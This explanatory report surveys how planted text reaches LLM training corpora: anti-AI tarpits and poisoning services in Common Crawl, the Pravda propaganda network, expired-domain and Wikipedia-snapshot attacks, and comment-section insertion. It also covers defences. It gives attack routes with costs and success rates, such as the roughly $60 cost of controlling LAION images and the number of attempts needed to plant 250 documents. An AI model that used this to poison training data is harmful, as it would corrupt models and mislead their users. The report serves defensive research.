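Researchers have found planted text in Common Crawl's snapshots and have traced at least one planted page into a finished training corpus. Planters can put text on new pages of their own site, which a crawler must first discover, or they can edit a page that crawlers already visit, in which case the text must stay there until a crawler returns.

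Most confirmed cases come from sites the planters run themselves. The evidence on text added to other people's pages is mainly estimates, because researchers have avoided tampering with live websites.

### Output from anti-AI tools

Some opponents of AI use software that feeds generated text to crawlers. A tarpit leads a crawler through an endless maze of generated pages to waste its time. A data-poisoning service supplies text and code with deliberate errors, in the hope that developers will train on them. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) looked for the output of these tools in Common Crawl.

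They searched posts from 25 Reddit communities for sites running such tools and found 173 candidates. After removing news links, code repositories and other false leads, they had eight sites that community members had publicly described as serving generated text. They looked up each site in Common Crawl's index and downloaded every stored page to check what it contained. These are the results for the six monthly crawls from January to June 2026:

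| Site | Captures | Distinct documents |
|---|---|---|
| Nepenthes, a tarpit | 511 | 495 |
| A tarpit that a blogger built | 179 | 55 |
| Poison Fountain, a data-poisoning service | 14 | 14 |
| The other five sites | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 704 | 564 |

The blogger's tarpit accounts for most of the difference between captures and documents, because it serves the same small set of pages under many URLs. One page appeared under 13 URLs.

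Zhang and colleagues checked by hand why Common Crawl had no generated text from the other five:

- One site blocked AI crawlers.
- One loaded its text with JavaScript, so Common Crawl stored the page without it.
- One returned only messages telling the crawler to slow down.
- One served ordinary blog pages.
- One, an independent copy of Poison Fountain, had no record in Common Crawl at all.

Three out of eight is a poor estimate of the chance that Common Crawl captures an ordinary planted page. The developers of the tools run all three captured sites, and people discuss those sites publicly. Nepenthes also received considerable press coverage. A new page on an unknown domain has none of this attention and fewer links for a crawler to follow. The sample also includes only sites that somebody mentioned on Reddit, and at least one of the eight had no generated text to capture. Even if the eight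 were a random sample of planted sites, the true rate could plausibly be between 14% and 69%.

The three-out-of-eight figure also counts sites rather than pages. A tarpit can generate new pages forever, so 511 captures are a negligible share of what Nepenthes could have served. When Zhang and colleagues ran a crawler on their own copy of another tarpit, Iocaine, the crawler still had 5,053 addresses left to visit after 1,500 requests. On an ordinary site of similar design, it ran out of addresses after 395 requests. A tarpit crawl ends only when the crawler reaches its own limits, which is one reason Common Crawl's domain budgets matter.

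The total of 564 documents excludes 88.5% of the tool output that Zhang and colleagues found in Common Crawl. They found the other 4,353 documents by also checking two sites run by Iocaine's developer, and left them out of the main count because no post in their data had mentioned the sites.

There could be more planted text that nobody can easily find. Poison Fountain generates new text for every request, and other site owners can serve its output from their own addresses. Zhang and colleagues collected 2,000 of its responses and looked for distinctive errors that could serve as fingerprints, but none of the errors they had confirmed by hand appeared more than once. Planted text can usually be found by searching a corpus for a known passage, but a passage from Poison Fountain would lead only to the response it came from. The researchers could identify the 14 captured documents because they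 knew which site to look up.

### From Common Crawl into FineWeb

Zhang and colleagues also checked whether any of this text had reached FineWeb. The released version they used ends with the June 2025 crawl. Only Nepenthes had captures from before then, with 53 pages in four crawls.

They scanned FineWeb's documents from two of those crawls, more than 443 million in total. The two crawls had captured 36 Nepenthes pages, and one of them was in FineWeb. Its FineWeb timestamp matched the Common Crawl timestamp to the second, so both records came from the same fetch. This is strong evidence of inclusion because it links a specific page and capture to the corpus.

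One page out of 36 is 2.8%, close to the 3.0% of archived Nepenthes pages that survived Zhang and colleagues' reconstruction of FineWeb's filters. With only one success, though, the true rate could be anywhere from below 0.1% to about 15%. The other 17 captured pages were in crawls that the researchers didn't scan, so FineWeb may contain more.

The page is nonsense. One passage reads "the Red Sox against the Dutch", and FineWeb's language filter classified the text as English with 98.5% confidence. The filters assessed the page's form but not its accuracy.

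Poison Fountain's text can look sensible and still be wrong. Three members of Zhang and colleagues' team checked 322 of its documents and found at least one error in 219 of them (68%), such as a false fact, broken logic or a reference to a programming function that doesn't exist. The filters they tested had no step that looked for such errors. The team did not train a model on the text, so their study doesn't show whether it would do any harm.

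### The Pravda network in Common Crawl

Political propaganda reaches Common Crawl in larger amounts. The Pravda network is a group of about 150 pro-Kremlin websites that republish material from Russian state media, officials and influencers. It published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots*.

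Few people seem to read these sites. The American Sunlight Project, a nonprofit, argues that the network's main purpose is probably to influence language models. Its researchers call this "LLM grooming" and explain the term in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*.

The best count of the network's pages in Common Crawl comes from *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), a report by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab. It reports that the archive held only 37 articles from the network in November 2024. A year later, the archive held roughly 40,000 from the English-language site alone. The site was growing much faster than the number of archived pages, so Common Crawl was capturing only part of what it published.

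DFRLab suggests that the domain had become more valuable to the crawler. That would be consistent with higher-ranked domains getting larger crawl budgets, and the published ranks could show whether the domain's rank rose before its number of captures did.

Spread over 12 monthly snapshots of about two billion pages each, 40,000 pages would be fewer than two per million. But even if curation removed 95% of them, 2,000 would remain, eight times the 250 documents that Souly and colleagues needed for their backdoor. This comparison shows only that the network is large enough, not that its propaganda would work, because propaganda, unlike a backdoor, has to compete with everything else in the training data about the same events.

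DFRLab goes further and concludes that training data "has already been compromised". It has good evidence that Common Crawl captured the pages, but its evidence about what models trained on comes from other material. DFRLab tested for memorised text by giving the opening sentence of a known article to Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large open model from Meta, and checking whether the model continued it correctly. The model's knowledge cutoff is December 2023, before the Pravda network published most of its articles, so the test couldn't show whether newer models had learned from them.

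The results for other propaganda were mixed:

| Source | Captures in Common Crawl | Could the model reproduce it? |
|---|---|---|
| An RT article from January 2023 with a false claim about US biological laboratories in Ukraine | At least 17 in 2023 | Yes, almost word for word |
| Reliable Russian News, part of a Russian influence campaign called Doppelgänger | Nearly 10,000 archived pages | No |

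The RT result shows that the article's text was in the training data, but not that it came from Common Crawl, because other websites may have republished it. DFRLab's test also recovered a Chinese state broadcaster's press release about a documentary, and press releases are normally written for republication.

The failure with Reliable Russian News is also hard to interpret. Meta may have filtered out its pages, as DFRLab suggests. But a model can train on an article without being able to recite it, so the test can't rule out that some of the 10,000 pages were in the training data.

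### What the chatbot audits measured

The most widely reported evidence about the Pravda network comes from chatbots' answers. In March 2025, the watchdog group NewsGuard published an audit of ten chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The audit tested them on 15 false stories that the network had spread between April 2022 and February 2025, according to The Decoder. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) reports that the chatbots repeated the network's claims in 33% of their responses.

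In the passage Meduza quotes, NewsGuard says the network was infiltrating the chatbots' "retrieved data", meaning pages they find through live search, although that headline refers to training data. Like the headline, the Alliance for Securing Democracy describes the audit as evidence that the network's content enters training data. The audit can't establish this, because a chatbot could give the same false answer whether it learned the claim in training or had just read it on a website.

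By DFRLab's count, Common Crawl held just 37 of the network's articles four months before NewsGuard published its audit, so training on that archive is unlikely to explain most of the results. Companies' own crawlers may have collected more, and models could have learned the same claims from the Russian state media that the network copies. But live search is a simpler explanation for stories that were only weeks or months old.

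The two routes also call for different responses. A chatbot's operator can immediately stop retrieving pages from a known propaganda site, but that doesn't remove anything the model learned from those pages in training.

### Changes to pages that datasets already include

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) described two ways to get altered material into a dataset without waiting for a crawler to find a new page. The researchers measured the opportunities to do this but did not poison any data.

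The contents of a dataset can change after publication if it lists web addresses instead of storing files. Many image datasets pair the address of each picture with a caption, and each developer has to download the pictures separately. If the domain that hosts a picture expires, someone else can buy it and put a different picture at the same address. Anyone who downloads the dataset later gets the new picture with the original caption.

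Carlini and colleagues examined ten datasets and calculated that controlling 0.01% of the images in one of them, LAION-400M (roughly 40,000 of 408 million), would have cost about $60. Older datasets generally had more expired domains, but new ones had them too. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, and on the day of its release in August 2022, 0.1% of its images were on expired domains that would have cost less than $1,000 in total to buy.

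To see whether anyone still downloaded these datasets, the researchers bought six expired domains from each and recorded the requests. Their servers returned an error instead of an image. They identified more than 800 downloads that an attacker who owned those domains could have poisoned.

They also searched two datasets for signs that somebody had already done this, looking for domains where both the owner and the pictures had changed. They found no malicious cases. One domain matched the pattern, but its new owner was a speculator who served an advertisement in place of every picture.

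Common Crawl's old snapshots don't have this weakness, because they store the text itself. But if a domain changes hands, future captures will contain whatever the new owner publishes, so its good record in earlier snapshots may no longer be a reason to trust it.

The other weakness concerns Wikipedia, which corpus builders usually download as complete copies released at regular intervals. Volunteers often undo vandalism within minutes, but a malicious edit that is online when Wikipedia copies the article remains in that copy after the live page has been corrected.

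Carlini and colleagues used records of past edits and past copies to estimate how often this could happen, without making any edits themselves. They estimated that an attacker could get malicious edits into 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles, and the median for other languages was 8.2%. They expect limits on editing and bans on suspicious accounts to keep a real attacker well below these rates. But English Wikipedia has millions of articles, so even a much lower rate could produce more than 250 altered documents.

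### Comments on other people's pages

Most corpora contain far more ordinary web pages than Wikipedia articles. Many of those pages have comment sections, which let strangers add text to a site they don't own. Graf and colleagues developed a method called HalfLife to estimate how much of this text would reach a training corpus.

The researchers took 181,857 pages from Common Crawl's December 2025 snapshot and detected comments on 3.4% of them. In stored copies of the pages with comments, they replaced existing comments with question-and-answer passages averaging 37.5 words. They then ran the altered copies through the text extractor and filters used for the Dolma 3 corpus.

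The extractor kept 71.9% of the inserted passages. The pages then went through three groups of filters. Rules about length, repetition and similar features let 28.8% through. The English-language filter kept 40.4% of those, and a quality classifier kept 47.1% of the pages that remained. Multiplying these three rates gives a pass rate of 5.5% for all the filters together.

The chance that an attempt on a randomly chosen page succeeds is therefore:

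0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 = 0.0013, or 0.13%

At that rate, getting 250 documents into the corpus would take 250 / 0.0013, or about 190,000 attempts. The table shows what would happen to them:

| Stage | Share that passes | Number remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Pages chosen at random | | 190,000 |
| The page has comments | 3.4% | 6,460 |
| The inserted text survives extraction | 71.9% | about 4,640 |
| The page survives the filters | 5.5% | about 255 |

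The paper's introduction gives the overall rate as 0.15%, which would reduce the number of attempts to about 167,000. Both figures come from a single set of filters.

Graf and colleagues compare the 0.13% with Wikipedia's share of the documents in Dolma 3, which is only 0.067%. That comparison would hold only if someone attempted an insertion on every page in Common Crawl. For a limited campaign, the number of attempts is more informative than the percentage.

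The estimate of 190,000 attempts is probably too low for a real campaign, because a page can display old comments without accepting new ones from strangers. In a separate count from the same snapshot, Graf and colleagues found 372,883 pages with comments, of which 84,429 (23%) had forms that accepted posts without an account. If only those pages were available and the other rates stayed the same, 250 documents would take more than 800,000 attempts. Even an open form may have spam protection that isn't visible in the stored page.

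The simulation also puts the new text into pages that Common Crawl has already stored. On the live web, the crawler would have to return to the page after someone posted the comment. That can take months for some pages, and moderators might delete the comment first.

These two conditions could change the result considerably. Suppose the crawler returns to half the pages in time for the next corpus, and moderators have already deleted the comment from 80% of those. Only one attempt in ten would get as far as the simulation assumes, so the 190,000 attempts would become 1.9 million. These rates are invented because HalfLife measures neither. Graf and colleagues chose not to post on real websites, but they confirmed on their own test sites that comments appear in the extracted text.

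The simulation is more informative about curation. Pages with their original comments passed the filters 7.2% of the time, compared with 5.5% for pages with inserted text. Graf and colleagues don't consider the difference significant. It may be small partly because the filters score whole documents. On a 750-word page, a comment of average length would be only 5% of the text, so the score would depend mostly on what the site's owner wrote.

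### Defences for corpus builders

When planted text is on the planter's own site, a builder who knows the domain can remove all its pages at once. DFRLab recommends auditing Common Crawl for such material before training, especially for smaller developers who rely on public data and may have weaker filters.

The Latvian company Tilde filtered propaganda from the training data for a model covering 34 European languages. It used lists of banned propaganda sites, such as the one kept by Latvia's media regulator, but still found anti-Ukrainian propaganda in the remaining Russian text (Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues, 2026, *TildeOpen LLM*). It then sorted the Russian documents into 200 groups by vocabulary and deleted the groups whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT topics. This removed about 5% of the Russian documents. The method may also delete accurate text, since an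 accurate Russian history of a war would probably use much of the same vocabulary as propaganda about it.

Domain blocklists miss propaganda on unlisted sites. Tonneau, Dubey and colleagues (2026), in *SWARM*, tested a blocklist on 2,183 search results in nine languages, which trained readers had checked for support of Russian propaganda narratives. The blocklist missed most of the documents that supported these narratives, partly because mainstream sites also carried such content. The share missed in a training corpus could differ from the share missed in these search results.

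Tonneau and colleagues had more success with language models that read the documents. The best one had an F1 score of 0.73 out of 1. F1 combines the share of documents supporting a propaganda claim that a system finds with the share of documents it flags that do support one. Smaller models often mistook an article about a propaganda claim for one that endorsed it, so a builder who relied on them could delete fact-checks.

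Public disclosures can help builders find sites that no blocklist includes yet. Zhang and colleagues recommend using them because community posts on Reddit led them to all three captured sites in their main count. The method doesn't depend on recognising the text, which is useful for a service whose output never repeats. But the two undisclosed sites held 88.5% of the tool output they found, so a builder who used only those posts would have missed most of it. Checking other sites run by the same developers would have found the rest.

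When text is planted on other people's pages, removing the whole domain would often discard much more good text than bad. Graf and colleagues suggest identifying comments before text extraction, so that a corpus builder can remove them or filter them separately. A separate filter would evaluate a planted comment only on its own words, so the article above it couldn't help it pass. Removing all comments would be simpler but would also lose useful material, such as readers' corrections.

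Website owners can reduce the problem before a crawler arrives by requiring accounts, limiting how quickly people can post and moderating repetitive comments. Graf and colleagues found that 85% of the pages with comments in their count run on WordPress, so better default settings there could protect a large share of them.

Graf and colleagues propose giving less weight to pages that accept posts without an account. Dataset builders could also adapt the check that Carlini and colleagues used for images, and flag domains where both the owner and the content have changed since an earlier snapshot. A match would only be a reason to review the new pages, since most domain sales are innocent.

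Comparing snapshots can narrow the search further. Graf and colleagues suggest flagging pages where new user comments have appeared since the last capture. Flagging every change would be much less useful. If 600,000 of a million pages had changed between two captures and 100 of those had gained planted text, a reviewer would find one planted text for every 6,000 pages flagged.

A builder could also keep a comment only if it is still there in a later capture, which would give moderators time to remove it. Carlini and colleagues propose a similar delay for Wikipedia, with trusted editors' corrections applied before each copy is released. They estimate that waiting one day instead of five minutes would raise the share of vandalism that editors catch from 50% to 90%. Copying the articles in random order over 24 hours would also help, because an attacker couldn't predict when a particular article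 would be copied.

Delays work less well for Common Crawl because its next capture of a page may be months away and the web as a whole has no equivalent of Wikipedia's editors. Carlini and colleagues also note that a page has no trusted original version to compare it with, and that an honest owner may change it as much as they like.

When a dataset lists web addresses, its maintainer can let developers check each download against a trusted original. The maintainer publishes a cryptographic hash of the original file, a short code that changes if the file changes at all, next to the address. Developers then discard any download whose hash doesn't match. The maintainers of six datasets added hashes after Carlini and colleagues contacted them.

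But harmless changes also fail the check. Of the 3.3 million images in a 2018 dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched the originals exactly. Using the codes would have discarded the other 1.8 million, even though the researchers had found no sign of an attack. When reviewers objected that the attack worked only on datasets without standard integrity checks, Carlini and colleagues replied that every large dataset released in the past decade lacked them.

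None of these checks establishes whether a statement is true. Zhang and colleagues recommend verifying facts and testing code, but they found this hard to automate. They asked six language models to look for errors in the Poison Fountain documents, using the same instructions as the human reviewers. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, the humans agreed with one another at 0.92, while the best model agreed with them at 0.57.

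Some developers use a language model to rewrite web text in a cleaner style before training. Graf and colleagues found that this removed almost all of the gibberish they had planted, but claims that one company was better than another survived in 65% of the rewritten documents, because a faithful paraphrase keeps a claim whether or not it is true.

Carlini and colleagues suggest trusting information only if it appears on many websites. An attacker would then have to plant the same claim on many sites instead of one. But the Pravda network already has about 150 sites that republish the same sources, so a dataset builder would need to count independent sources instead of domains.
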